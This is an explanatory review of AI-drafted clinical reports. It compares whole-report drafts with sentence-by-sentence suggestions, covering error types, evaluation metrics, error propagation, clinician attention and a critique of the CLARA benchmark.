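# AI drafting of clinical reports with a physician in the loop: sentence-by-sentence suggestion compared with whole-report drafts

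## AI drafts of clinical reports and how their errors are counted

A clinical report is a clinician's signed record of the findings of an examination and the conclusions drawn from them. A radiologist writes one for an X-ray, a neurologist for an EEG (a recording of the brain's electrical activity), and a family doctor writes a note after a visit. AI can now write much of this text for a clinician to check and sign, mainly in two ways. With a whole-report draft, the AI writes the complete report before the clinician starts to edit. With sentence suggestions, the AI offers a sentence or a shorter continuation as the clinician writes, and the clinician accepts, edits or rejects each one. It is an open question which way leaves fewer errors in the signed report and how much time it takes. The answer depends partly on when the AI text enters the work and partly on what counts as an error.

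### One chest X-ray, from image to signature

Suppose a hospital doctor has just put a central line into a patient, a thin tube that runs through a vein to a point near the heart. The doctor orders a chest X-ray to check the tube's position and to look for a pneumothorax, air that has leaked between the lung and the chest wall and can collapse the lung. A technologist takes the image, and a radiologist opens it next to any earlier ones. The radiologist describes the image in a section headed "findings", then summarizes the findings in an "impression", the conclusion that the ordering doctor is likely to read first.

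Under the American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, revised in 2025, every report except a brief one should have an impression, and the final report needs proofreading. An electronic signature is enough to finalize it. If the treating doctor cannot wait, the radiologist can issue a preliminary report and should tell the doctor about any significant change in the final version as soon as possible. Corrections after the signature go into an addendum, a note attached to the finished report.

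To produce a whole-report draft, a vision-language model (an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text) processes the X-ray when it arrives, so the radiologist opens the case with the findings and impression already filled in. Companies are moving toward this in the United States. Reuter reported in *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* (2026) that the Food and Drug Administration had given its "breakthrough" designation to an Aidoc tool, still in development, that would write preliminary chest X-ray reports covering more than 100 findings. The designation speeds up review but does not permit sale. A company statement from November, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), announced the same status for another product that drafts radiology reports.

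Sentence suggestions appear later than whole-report drafts, while the radiologist is writing. When the radiologist types "There is a small left", the software may suggest "pneumothorax", or it may suggest a full sentence about the heart after the radiologist finishes the one about the lungs. The radiologist makes a small decision about each suggestion, and the text already on the page can shape the next one. Neither sentence suggestions nor whole-report drafts guarantee that the radiologist studies the image before reading what the AI wrote.

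### Three writing tasks

Studies of "AI-drafted reports" cover three tasks, and the error rate on one is a poor guide to the error rates on the others. The hardest task is writing a report from an image, because the AI has to detect a finding such as a pneumothorax as well as describe it. The radiologist then has to check the draft against the image.

Writing an impression from findings is a narrower task, because the radiologist has already looked at the image and described what is there, and the AI only condenses that description. The AI can still make mistakes. *RadCoT*, a 2026 paper on error detection, gives the example of a liver cyst that appears in the findings but not in the impression. A reader can catch this omission by comparing the two sections.

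An AI drafts a visit note from a recorded conversation between clinician and patient, and there may be no image. The clinician was in the room, so they check the draft against memory or the recording. Typical errors are omitting a symptom the patient mentioned or including an examination that never took place. Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026), in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review of 101 studies, separate image-to-report writing from impression writing for a similar reason. Their review covers only imaging, not visit notes.

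### Omissions, commissions and clinical significance

An omission is a clinically relevant finding missing from the report. A commission is a statement that the image, recording or patient record does not support. Either error is clinically significant if expert reviewers judge that it could change the patient's care.

An invented example shows the difference. Suppose that a correct report on the patient with the central line reads: "The heart is mildly enlarged. The tip of the central line lies in the superior vena cava. There is a small left pneumothorax. There is no pleural effusion." (The superior vena cava is the large vein above the heart, where the tip belongs. A pleural effusion is fluid around the lung.) An AI draft gets the line and the effusion right and three other things wrong:

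| On the X-ray | In the AI draft | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Mildly enlarged heart, known for years and stable | Nothing | Omission, unlikely to change care |
| Normal right lung base | "There is minor scarring at the right lung base." | Commission, unlikely to change care |
| Small left pneumothorax | "There is no left pneumothorax." | Clinically significant error |

A reviewer could count the last row as one error or two, because the draft lacks a real finding and also contains a false statement. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) pairs findings in the two reports that concern the same thing and then grades each pair, so a reversed finding counts once. In the paper's worked example, the reference report has "moderate pulmonary edema" (fluid in the lungs) and the AI report has "no pulmonary edema". The AI report also adds a pneumonia that the reference lacks and leaves out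 the words "no pulmonary embolism", which makes three significant errors. Leaving out a normal finding is often harmless, but this omission is the most serious of the three errors because the doctor had ordered the scan to rule out an embolism, a clot in the lung's arteries.

Real drafts fail in similar ways. Radiologists who reviewed AI-written chest X-ray reports for *TransXplainRRG* (2026) found missed masses and nodules, findings in the wrong place, and abnormalities that were not there. The model also often reported some of a patient's tubes and lines but left out the rest. This error is less obvious, because a reader who sees one tube correctly described may not think to look for another. A wrong side, size or place meets the definition of a commission, since the image does not support the statement, but many schemes give such errors their own category.

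Researchers judge the significance of an error by different standards. *ReEvalMed* (2025) treats an error as significant if it could lead to different clinical action, such as reporting an 8 cm tumor as 4 cm. One of the datasets behind *FineRadScore* (2024) uses five grades, from "no error" through "not actionable" to "emergent". The choice of which errors to count greatly affects the totals. Corbière and colleagues had a language model rewrite 100 CT reports (a CT scan builds a detailed image from many X-rays) in three versions each, with up to seven planted errors per version, all meant to be significant. Two radiologists read each version without knowing what the model had planted. They logged 1,582 errors and called only 29% significant. Two studies of the same drafts could therefore report error counts that differ more than threefold if one counts every error and the other counts only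 significant ones.

Findings that an AI draft wrongly adds deserve as much attention as those it misses. When Corbière and colleagues scored 13 AI models that write CT reports, most left more significant errors than a standard "everything normal" template filled in without looking at the scan. The models did find real abnormalities, but they reported more unsupported findings than correct ones.

### What each measure catches and misses

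Having experts read every report is slow and expensive, so most technical studies use an automatic score that compares the AI text with a reference report written by a human. The oldest scores count shared words. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, calculates the share of one-word strings in the AI text that also occur in the reference, and does the same for strings of two, three and four words. It then combines the four shares into a number between 0 and 1 and lowers the score if the AI text is too short.

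BLEU scores a dangerous version of the invented report far higher than a correct one. Changing only the third sentence, to "There is no left pneumothorax", still gives a BLEU of about 0.87, because nearly every other string matches. A terse but entirely correct version reads "Mild cardiomegaly. Central line tip in SVC. Small left pneumothorax. No pleural effusion." It has no four-word string in common with the reference, so its BLEU is 0 unless the software applies a smoothing correction.

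*CIDEr* (2014), a score designed for image captions, also compares strings of one to four words but gives more weight to rare ones. This helps with findings that few reports contain, but a stock phrase such as "no pneumothorax", which appears in a large share of chest reports, carries little weight even when it is false. The report does still lose credit for lacking "small left pneumothorax". Newer scores compare meaning instead of exact words. They are fairer to paraphrase, but a plausible but wrong statement can still score well, according to the 2026 review *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation*.

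CheXbert F1 compares the labels of two reports rather than their wording. Smit, Jain and colleagues (2020) trained CheXbert to read a chest X-ray report and fill in 14 labels, including pneumothorax, edema and support devices. Most labels can be positive, negative, uncertain or blank. Researchers run the program on the AI report and on the reference, then compute F1, which combines the share of the AI report's positive labels that are right with the share of the reference's positive labels that the AI report recovers. This catches the reversed pneumothorax but misses a pneumothorax on the wrong side or a central line that ends in the wrong vein, because "pneumothorax" and "support devices" stay positive either way.

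CheXbert's labels contain errors. Measured against a radiologist's labels, CheXbert averaged an F1 of 0.798, close to a second radiologist's 0.805, but its score varied widely between labels. It was 0.928 for pneumothorax and 0.664 for lung lesions, which include nodules and masses. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* later introduced a second labeler because CheXbert's performance varied on its data. Some papers also average over all 14 labels and others over five common ones, according to the review *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation*, so published CheXbert scores may not be comparable.

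Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Scores*, tested how well these scores distinguish dangerous errors from harmless rewording. They used 400 pairs of reports from the *ReEvalMed* benchmark, half differing by a clinically significant error and half only by harmless variation. For each score, they chose the cutoff that gave the best result on whichever half it classified less accurately. BLEU was right on 19% of each half and CheXbert on 47% and 49%, while random guessing would give about 50%. BLEU therefore mostly ranked the pairs the wrong way round, presumably because a dangerous change can be a single word while a harmless one can rewrite the sentence.

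Language models used as judges did much better at spotting errors but often overcounted them. GPT-5.1 flagged 98.5% of the pairs with a significant error but recognized only 42.5% of the harmless pairs as harmless. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more even, at 91.5% and 84%. Judges that work finding by finding seem more trustworthy. Radiologists who audited RadMatch's decisions on 60 cases agreed with 93.6% of the errors it had counted. But all these scores treat the reference report as correct, so they penalize an AI draft for mentioning a nodule that the radiologist who wrote the reference missed.

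Hospitals have their own error measures, based on signed reports. In RADPEER, the American College of Radiology's peer-review program, a radiologist who reads a new scan also scores the earlier report on the same part of the body. The college's *RADPEER Instructions and FAQ* defines a score of 1 as agreement, 2 as an understandable miss, and 3 as a miss that a radiologist should avoid most of the time. Scores of 2 and 3 can carry an "a" if the discrepancy is unlikely to be clinically significant and a "b" if it is likely to be. A report gets no score if the patient never has another scan of that area. Reviewers also disagree with each other. Godt reported in the trade publication *Health Imaging* that a study by Bender and colleagues found a kappa of 0.11 for agreement between RADPEER scores, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In 20 cases, the reviewers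 could not agree on whether there was a discrepancy.

Addenda are an imperfect record of diagnostic errors because most of them deal with other problems. In *Performance of a Chest Radiography AI Algorithm*, Kaviani, Digumarthy and colleagues (2022) found 3,469 chest X-ray reports with an addendum. About three-quarters of the addenda dealt with typing errors, wrong templates, missing sign-offs or communication problems. After further exclusions, 279 reports remained with a missed finding or a wrong side. Missed pneumothorax was the most common problem, with 100 cases. They warn that addenda underestimate the number of misses, since errors that go unnoticed are never corrected. A drop in addenda after a hospital introduces AI drafts could therefore mean fewer errors or less checking.

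Edit burden is the time and the number of changes needed to turn AI text into a report that the clinician will sign. Researchers time the reporting and compute an edit distance, often the number of words that differ between the AI text and the signed text. Neither measure shows how important the changes are. Correcting the false "no left pneumothorax" in the invented draft takes two word changes, while expanding the terse version to suit a hospital's house style takes more than a dozen. A clinician who signs a draft unread also gets the best possible result on both measures. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output against other evidence, makes signing with little checking a realistic concern. Acceptance rates have the same weakness. They also count different units, since an accepted suggestion may be four words long and an accepted draft is an entire report.

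### Three comparisons, one of which answers the question

In many studies, clinicians report some cases with AI drafts or suggestions and others without AI help. These studies show whether a particular tool improved on unaided work in that setting, but not which form of help is better. If whole-report drafts lowered errors from 10 to 8 per 100 reports in one hospital, and sentence suggestions lowered them from 6 to 5 in another, the difference in results could come from the cases, the clinicians, the AI model or the way reviewers counted errors.

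Other studies, including nearly all those that use BLEU or CheXbert, compare uncorrected AI drafts with human text. A model with many obvious errors might do less harm after review than one with a few errors that clinicians overlook, but this comparison cannot distinguish the two cases.

Only a study comparing sentence suggestions with whole-report drafts can directly test which leaves fewer errors. Ideally, the same clinicians would report similar cases with the same underlying model, using full drafts for some and sentence suggestions for others. Reviewers who did not know which method was used would then count errors of omission and commission in the signed reports. No known clinical study has done this, so the case for either method rests on indirect evidence.

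## Why the length of a suggestion could change the error rate

Most language models produce text from left to right in small pieces, and each new piece depends on the input and on everything already written. For a clinical report, the input is the image plus whatever the hospital supplies with it, such as the reason for the scan. Suggesting one sentence at a time lets a clinician correct a sentence before the model continues, which changes what the model is likely to write next.

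### The probability of a report

Call the image and its accompanying information $x$, and the sentences of the report $s_1$ to $s_n$. The probability that a model assigns to the whole report is

$$P(s_1,\dots,s_n \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(s_i \mid x, s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})$$

The probability of a report given the image is the probability of the first sentence given the image, times the probability of the second given the image and the first, and so on to the end. This is the chain rule of probability, so it favors neither method by itself. But in a whole-report draft, the earlier sentences are the model's own unchecked output, whereas with sentence suggestions, a clinician has written, edited or accepted each of them.

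For the earlier invented patient with a new central line and a small left pneumothorax, a whole-report draft might state early on, "There is no left pneumothorax." That sentence would make "The lungs are fully expanded" a more likely continuation, along with an impression of "No complication of line placement." One misreading could thus lead to three false statements. With sentence suggestions, the radiologist could correct the first sentence, making the other two less likely to appear.

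The same mechanism can also reinforce a clinician's mistake. If the radiologist overlooks the pneumothorax and types "There is no left pneumothorax", the software may suggest that the lungs are fully expanded. To the radiologist, this looks like agreement from a second reader, but the suggestion is based partly on what the radiologist just typed. A whole-report draft made from the image alone doesn't depend on that text, so it is more likely to contradict the mistake.

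### How far errors spread

Both effects depend on how much weight a model gives to the text compared with the image. *DRRG* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a chest X-ray. The radiologist had reported no definite infiltrate (an abnormal shadow in the lung, often from infection) and noted that there were no older images for comparison. A left-to-right model generated "some patchy areas of alveolar infiltrate", followed by text saying that the lungs looked slightly worse than the day before, that infection was possible and that a small effusion was hard to exclude.

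Zhou and colleagues interpret this as an early error contributing to the later ones. That is plausible, but a hazy image could have caused several of the errors separately, and they did not rerun the model with the infiltrate removed. The draft's first sentence had also called a catheter "new", which already implies an earlier image.

Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*, ran that kind of experiment on everyday photographs. When they removed nonexistent objects from only the second sentence of a model's description, the later sentences also contained fewer nonexistent objects. They then had the model produce five candidates for every sentence. An object-detection program tested whether the objects in each candidate were in the picture, and the model continued from a candidate that passed. The share of descriptions with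 a nonexistent object fell from 52.7% to 33.5%, but generation was slower.

This is the closest machine equivalent to a clinician approving sentences. I would put more weight on the one-sentence result, because checking every sentence both removes errors and stops them from spreading. But objects in photographs are easier to verify than findings on an X-ray.

Models can build on errors they are able to recognize. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 could identify 67% and 87% of their own mistakes when asked about them separately. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that even large models, when they answered without a reasoning step, became less accurate as researchers put more errors into their history. Those tasks ran to 100 turns, though, and a seven-sentence report leaves less room for errors to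 accumulate.

Recognizing an error in a draft does not always keep a model from being influenced by it. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), some models that correctly judged a draft solution to an arithmetic puzzle to be wrong partly recovered, but others still did much worse than without the draft. Deleting the error, as a clinician's edit does, therefore seems safer than asking the model to check its own text.

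The evidence that models continue a user's mistakes is at least as strong. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues gave three commercial models coding and spatial-reasoning problems together with a wrong answer. When the wrong answer came from the user, accuracy fell by an average of 45% in coding and 39% in spatial reasoning. When it appeared as the model's own earlier answer, accuracy fell by 36% and 37%. Some medical vision-language models are even more susceptible. In *EchoBench* (2025), a few followed misleading cues from the user more than 95% of the time.

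A false statement may affect the model less in a report than in these tests. In the tests, users proposed an answer to the same question the model had to solve, whereas the next sentence of a report often concerns a different part of the body. For example, a false statement about the pneumothorax may have little influence on a suggestion about the spine.

### How many errors remain

Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues (2024), in *MAIRA-2*, provide realistic numbers for a worked example, although their model is now two years old. MAIRA-2 writes the findings section of chest X-ray reports. A thoracic radiologist went through 20 of its drafts, which contained 135 phrases, each a short sentence about one observation. The radiologist left 123 of them unedited by the paper's count. That makes about seven phrases per report, of which about 9% needed a change. (The paper's own list of corrections shows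 13 changed phrases rather than 12, which would put the rate nearer 10%.)

Suppose a report has 7 sentences and each has a 9% chance of containing an error. On average, 7 × 0.09 = 0.63 errors enter each report. If the clinician catches 60% of them, about one error remains for every four reports. If the clinician catches 80%, about one remains for every eight.

A method that raised the catch rate from 60% to 80% would therefore halve the errors in signed reports. But both rates are assumptions, and the formula doesn't show that sentence suggestions have the higher one. If whole-report drafts had it instead, they would leave half as many errors as sentence suggestions. Which method is more accurate depends on these two rates, which researchers can measure by deliberately inserting errors into AI text.

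This calculation leaves out the possibility that one error leads to others. To include it, we assume that an uncorrected error raises the chance of further errors in the rest of the report. In a whole-report draft, every error has this effect, because the clinician can't correct anything until the model has finished. With sentence-by-sentence suggestions, only the errors that the clinician misses have this effect. The table gives the average number of errors left in each signed report.

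| Effect of an uncorrected error on later sentences | Whole-report draft, 60% caught | Sentence suggestions, 60% caught | Sentence suggestions, 80% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Error rate doubles to 18% | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Error rate rises fivefold to 45% | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

If an error doubles the later error rate, stopping its spread prevents only about 0.03 errors per report. That advantage would disappear if deciding one sentence at a time lowered the clinician's catch rate from 60% to about 56%. If an error raises the later error rate fivefold, the catch rate would have to fall to about 49% to cancel the advantage. So unless one error makes later errors much more likely, the effect of sentence suggestions on the clinician's attention matters more than their effect on the model.

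The MAIRA-2 drafts show no sign that one error makes later errors much more likely. If errors were independent, about half of all seven-sentence drafts would have no faulty phrase (0.91⁷ ≈ 0.52), and 10 of the 20 had none. If errors spread strongly, they would have been concentrated in fewer drafts. In two drafts, the incorrect phrase "The bony structures are intact" came before correct descriptions of abnormal bones, so the error did not carry over. Twenty drafts are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

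### What approval of each sentence misses

Although the radiologist left 91% of the MAIRA-2 phrases unchanged, only 6 of the 20 drafts needed no correction. This is partly because a report contains several phrases, any of which can be wrong, and partly because some drafts left text out. Of the 25 corrections, 11 were edits to a phrase, 2 were deletions and 12 were new phrases. Bannur and colleagues classed 15 as omissions, counting the 12 new phrases and three edits that added to a true but incomplete phrase. One of those incomplete phrases mentioned degenerative changes in the spine but not the compression fractures.

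Four of the 14 corrected drafts had omissions but no faulty phrases. One, for a patient with chest pain, left out the two broken ribs that explained the pain. A clinician approving that draft one sentence at a time could have judged every sentence correctly and still signed a report with a clinically significant error. The only other error the radiologist rated as significant was also an omission, of an infiltrate in part of the left lung.

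This test measured the quality of whole-report drafts but did not compare them with sentence suggestions or unaided writing. It relied on one radiologist, who consulted the original report before finishing the corrections, and most of the cases were simple.

Even so, omissions could matter a lot. Twelve missing phrases in 20 reports is 0.6 per report, almost as many as the 0.63 faulty sentences in the worked example. Even if sentence suggestions raised the catch rate for faulty sentences from 60% to 80%, whole-report drafts would end up with the same number of errors as long as their readers noticed an extra 21% of the missing findings.

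It is unclear which method would reveal more omissions. A radiologist can compare a finished draft with a mental checklist and may notice that it doesn't mention the ribs. With sentence-by-sentence suggestions, the software might never suggest a sentence about the ribs, and the radiologist has no finished text to check until they decide to stop. However, a radiologist who is still writing may go through the image in their usual order and describe the ribs without a prompt.

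*A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with MAIRA-X, a successor to MAIRA-2. Nine radiologists assessed uncorrected AI reports and the original human-written reports for 561 X-ray studies, with three reviewers per study. The share of sentences without errors was almost the same, at 97.4% for the AI and 97.7% for the originals. But 12.7% of the AI reports had at least one omission, against 8.0% of the originals. Most of that difference does not show up in the sentence scores.

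Better checking of individual sentences also prevents fewer errors as models improve. At MAIRA-X's error rate of 2.6% per sentence, a seven-sentence report has about 0.18 errors before checking. Raising the catch rate from 60% to 80% would prevent about 0.04 errors per report instead of 0.13.

The catch rate is also less well defined than the arithmetic implies, because it depends on who decides what counts as an error. For more than 80% of the errors that Sharma and colleagues recorded, only one of the three reviewers flagged the problem.

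### What each method does to attention

The best argument that sentence suggestions would produce more checking is that each one usually makes a single claim and cannot enter the report until the clinician acts. When "There is no left pneumothorax" appears as a suggestion, the radiologist has one thing to look for on one side of the chest. In a whole-report draft, the same sentence sits among six others that are mostly correct, and the radiologist approves all seven with one signature.

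Sentence-by-sentence suggestion requires so many decisions that accepting could easily become a habit. A radiologist who reports 60 X-rays in a shift, with seven suggestions each, makes 420 decisions. At a 9% error rate, about ten in eleven suggestions are correct. At 2.6%, about 37 in 38 are. A better model would strengthen the habit because accepting would almost always turn out to be right. Requiring a keystroke for each suggestion does not ensure that the radiologist looks at the image.

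A different risk with a whole-report draft is that a radiologist who reads it first may look mainly for what it describes, and may stop searching too early if it reports nothing abnormal. Sharma and colleagues warn that radiologists could approve a draft without noticing omitted findings, but did not test this. A draft can also alert the radiologist to a finding, such as a small nodule behind the heart. Sentence suggestions can do this too, if the software mentions the nodule before the radiologist finishes writing.

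Whole-report drafts also make contradictions easier to see. A clinician who reads both "The bony structures are intact" and "There are degenerative changes of the spine" has a reason to look at the bones again. With sentence-by-sentence suggestions, the clinician would have to judge the first statement before seeing the second, then go back if the second raised doubts.

The error rate may depend heavily on whether the clinician examines the image before reading any AI text. Looking at the image first should reduce anchoring (the pull of the first answer one reads) under either method. If one group in a study reads a full draft immediately and another receives suggestions only after starting to write, a difference in errors could come from the timing of the text rather than its length.

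### What the checking costs in time

A simple model of review time leaves out the first look at the image and counts only the work on the text. Suppose that the clinician needs $r$ seconds to read and check a sentence and $f$ seconds to fix an error. Let $p$ be the chance that a sentence is wrong, and $c_d$ the share of errors caught in a draft. For a whole-report draft of $n$ sentences, the time is

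$$T_{\text{draft}} = nr + npc_df$$

Sentence suggestions add $d$ seconds per sentence for waiting, deciding and moving between the text and the image. With $c_s$ as their catch rate, the time is

$$T_{\text{sentence}} = n(r+d) + npc_sf$$

As an illustration, suppose checking a sentence takes 4 seconds, fixing an error takes 10 seconds, and sentence-by-sentence suggestion adds a 2-second delay per sentence. With the earlier 9% error rate and catch rates of 60% for drafts and 80% for suggestions, a report takes about 32 seconds with a draft and 47 with suggestions. The extra 15 seconds prevent 0.13 errors, or about two minutes per prevented error. At MAIRA-X's lower error rate, this rises to about six and a half minutes, which could be worthwhile to avoid missing a pneumothorax but too long for old scarring.

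These timings are guesses, and the model underestimates the time lost to bad drafts. A clinician may have to reorganize or delete a draft with many errors after reading all of it, while a bad suggestion wastes only a few seconds. The time per sentence also varies, because clinicians can save time under both methods by checking less, which lowers the catch rate. They could also spend the 15 seconds saved by a whole-report draft on a second look at the image, which might catch more errors than sentence suggestions would.

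### Predictions

These arguments lead to predictions that experiments can test:

- If a model's own errors spread, replacing its earlier sentences with correct ones should make its later sentences more accurate for the same image. Benchmarks of CLARA, a system that completes reports sentence by sentence, bear on this.
- If suggestions follow the clinician's text more than the image, swapping the image while keeping the text should change them very little.
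- If separate decisions force clinicians to check, they should catch more of the same seeded errors in sentence suggestions than in whole-report drafts. If accepting becomes a habit, the advantage should shrink over a shift, and shrink further with a more accurate model.
- Sentence suggestions should reduce commissions more than omissions. An equal fall in both would suggest that clinicians were also searching the image more thoroughly.
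- Any advantage should persist when both groups have the same total time per case. If it disappears, the extra time was doing the work.

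## Benchmark tests of sentence-by-sentence generation: CLARA

In *CLARA*, Biswal, Xiao and colleagues (2020) made an early case for completing clinical reports sentence by sentence. They objected that whole-report drafts contained errors that doctors had to find and correct, saved no time when a doctor wanted to add something, and ignored each doctor's preferences. Their system writes one sentence at a time with guidance from the doctor. Its neural networks are now obsolete, but some later papers on interactive reporting use the same kind of test. In this test, a program stands in for the doctor by supplying text from a finished report, the AI writes the rest, and the result is scored against that report. As in most benchmarks, no one corrects the AI text before it is compared with the human text.

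### How CLARA writes a sentence

The doctor can guide CLARA in two ways. Anchor words set the topics of the report and come from a fixed list, with 13 terms for X-rays (such as "pneumothorax" and "fracture") and 9 for EEGs (such as "seizure"). The doctor can also type the first few words of a sentence. For the invented patient with a new central line and a small left pneumothorax, CLARA might produce one sentence like this:

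1. A neural network converts the X-ray into a list of numbers that describe its visual features.
2. The doctor chooses the anchor word "pneumothorax" and types "There is a small".
3. A search engine looks for these words in a store of sentences from past reports. It favors matches on rare words and gives extra weight to sentences that doctors have used often. Suppose it returns "There is a small right apical pneumothorax", which a doctor once wrote about someone else. ("Apical" means at the top of the lung.)
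4. A second network rewrites the retrieved sentence to fit the image. If the visual features point to the left side, the result could be "There is a small left pneumothorax."
5. CLARA moves on to the next sentence and carries over a numerical summary of the last one.

In the paper's notation, the last two steps are

$$z_l = \mathrm{LSTM}_{\text{encoder}}(S_l, f, z_{l-1}), \qquad y_l = \mathrm{LSTM}_{\text{decoder}}(z_l)$$

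$S_l$ is the retrieved sentence, $f$ the image features, $z_{l-1}$ the summary carried over from the previous sentence, and $y_l$ the new sentence. An LSTM is an older type of network that processes text word by word. The paper does not describe recomputing $z_{l-1}$ after a doctor edits a sentence. Without that step, the model would still generate the next sentence using a summary of the uncorrected one.

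If the doctor gives no anchor words, a classifier predicts them from the image. CLARA can then write the complete report alone, which amounts to a whole-report draft. The paper calls some of its tests "report level" and others "sentence level", but they differ only in how much guidance CLARA receives. CLARA generates one sentence at a time in both, so the amount of text a doctor reviews at once is the same.

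In one of the paper's examples, a radiologist had described a calcified granuloma, usually a harmless scar from an old infection, at the base of the right lung. CLARA's search returned "Granuloma is present", and the rewriting step changed this to "Granuloma is present right side." The radiologist had also reported an ill-defined opacity in the same area that had not appeared on the previous study. CLARA's report leaves it out, although a new opacity is more likely to need follow-up than an old scar.

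### What the guidance added

Biswal and colleagues tested CLARA on 7,470 chest X-ray images with reports from Indiana University and on about 30,000 EEG recordings from two hospitals. They used 20% of each dataset for the final test and kept each patient's data in only one part. For X-rays, CLARA wrote the findings section, with these results:

| System | Guidance from the simulated doctor | CIDEr | BLEU-4 | Finding accuracy |
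|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier system on each measure | None | 0.343 | 0.162 | 0.823 |
| CLARA, predicted anchor words | None | 0.359 | 0.199 | 0.871 |
| CLARA, supplied anchor words | Anchor words | 0.374 | 0.234 | 0.894 |
| CLARA, five supplied anchor words | More anchor words | 0.393 | 0.248 | Not reported |
| CLARA, sentence openings | First few words of each sentence | 0.425 | 0.254 | Not reported |

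The accuracy figures in the last column come from a classifier trained on doctors' reports to recognize which findings a text describes, then run on the generated reports. CLARA with supplied anchor words scored 7.1 percentage points higher than the better of two earlier systems. With predicted anchor words, when the simulated doctor contributed nothing, it still scored 4.8 points higher, so the guidance added 2.3 points. On the two EEG datasets, guidance added 2.6 and 0.7 points. Most of the improvement in accuracy therefore came from a better generator rather than from interaction.

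The CIDEr scores follow a similar pattern for small amounts of guidance. With one supplied anchor word, CLARA scored 0.356, slightly below the 0.359 it reached by predicting the words itself. The largest single gain came with sentence openings, but the comparison with earlier systems is least fair there, because those systems evidently received no openings or anchor words. Their X-ray scores are identical in the "report level" and "sentence level" results.

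Some of the paper's claims also overstate its results. Biswal and colleagues report that predicted anchor words raise CIDEr by 17–30% over the best earlier systems, but their results show gains of 4.7% for X-rays and 3.9% and 12.6% for the EEG datasets. They also write that the search step alone beats the earlier systems on CIDEr, but it does so on only one of the three datasets. The paper also contains a second conclusion about a different project, on matching doctors to clinical trials, so its smaller differences deserve some caution.

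The X-ray dataset is a further problem because so many of its reports are normal. *Radiological Report Generation as Grounded Set Prediction* (2026) tested the effect of giving every patient the same "normal" report. It used GREEN, a score in which a language model compares the findings in two reports. On the Indiana X-rays, the constant report scored 0.615, while CheXagent-2, a model with 3.1 billion parameters, scored 0.407. On MIMIC-CXR, a larger collection from a Boston hospital, the constant report scored 0.160 and CheXagent-2 scored 0.310. When every type of finding counted equally, the constant report's F1 on the Indiana data was 0.040, compared with 0.277 for CheXagent-2.

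CLARA's accuracy score of 0.894 has the same weakness if it gives credit for every finding correctly left out. Biswal and colleagues did not report how using the same normal report for every patient would score, so it is hard to tell how much of CLARA's score comes from abnormalities it described.

### Guidance taken from the answer

The sentence openings were the first few words of each sentence in the reports that CLARA was meant to reproduce. The paper is less explicit about where the supplied anchor words came from, calling them "predefined for each report". For X-rays they are the labels of CheXpert, a program that extracts findings from report text, so they very probably came from the reference reports too. Biswal and colleagues acknowledge that the guidance often reappears in CLARA's output "as these words are part of the reports".

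This can raise a text score without making the report more accurate. Suppose the reference sentence is "There is a small left pneumothorax" and the simulated doctor supplies everything but the last word. If CLARA completes it with "effusion", the finding is wrong, but five of the six words match and the sentence gets a BLEU score of 0.76. The paper does not report how long the openings were or whether the scores excluded them.

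A later paper, *LaB-RAG* (Song, Subramanyam and colleagues, 2024), tested how much correct labels improve generated reports. Its system retrieved similar past reports and passed them to a language model with a list of findings. The system normally predicted that list from the X-ray, because using labels from the target report would be "data-leakage". To estimate the best possible result, Song and colleagues also tried the leaked labels. The F1 for CheXbert's labels rose from 0.524 to 0.942, but RadGraph F1, which also compares details such as the location of a finding, rose only from 0.187 to 0.219. The system could repeat the labels but still described the findings poorly. Song and colleagues cite earlier work with radiologists in which a RadGraph F1 of 0.25 corresponded to about three major errors per report.

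Some newer systems directly encourage this kind of copying. *Eyes on the Image* (2025) prompts a language model to prefer exact phrases from a list of clinical keywords so that its output better matches the reference.

Taking guidance from the reference report is still a reasonable way to simulate a doctor who already knows the findings. CLARA's results support the limited claim that the software can write a good sentence about a pneumothorax once a radiologist has seen it and entered it. They don't show that doctors would make fewer errors, because the simulated doctor never makes any. A real radiologist who overlooks a nodule won't supply the anchor word "lung lesion" or start a sentence about it. Anchor words predicted from the image look more promising than supplied ones for preventing omissions, because they could draw attention to something the doctor missed, but CLARA's tests did not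 include a doctor who might have noticed them.

### The expert rating

Biswal and colleagues also asked for a clinical opinion, but only on EEG reports. The raters saw a doctor's report, CLARA's report and one from an earlier system side by side and gave scores from 0 to 5. CLARA averaged 3.74 and the earlier system 2.52. The number of raters is unclear because the paper refers first to "an expert neurologist" and then to "experts" and "clinicians". The paper also omits the number of reports rated and whether the raters knew which system had written each one.

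A gap of 1.22 points probably means that the raters found CLARA's text more useful. But they judged finished text that nobody edited or signed. The results don't include the number of errors left after review or the editing time, although these were two of the paper's main criticisms of whole-report drafts.

### Later benchmarks of guided reporting

If errors spread from sentence to sentence, a system that writes each sentence independently should be more accurate. *Interactive and Explainable Region-guided Radiology Report Generation* (2023) introduced such a system, RGRG. It detects regions of the chest, selects the important ones and writes a sentence about each from that region alone. A radiologist could also restrict it to chosen regions. *ChEX* (Müller, Kaissis and Rueckert, 2024) extended this control to text queries.

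Song and colleagues compared RGRG with CXRMate, which writes the findings as one continuous text. CXRMate scored higher on both CheXbert F1 (0.469 against 0.435) and RadGraph F1 (0.247 against 0.215). This is weak evidence because the systems differ in much more than sentence order, but it does not suggest that generating sentences independently is a large advantage.

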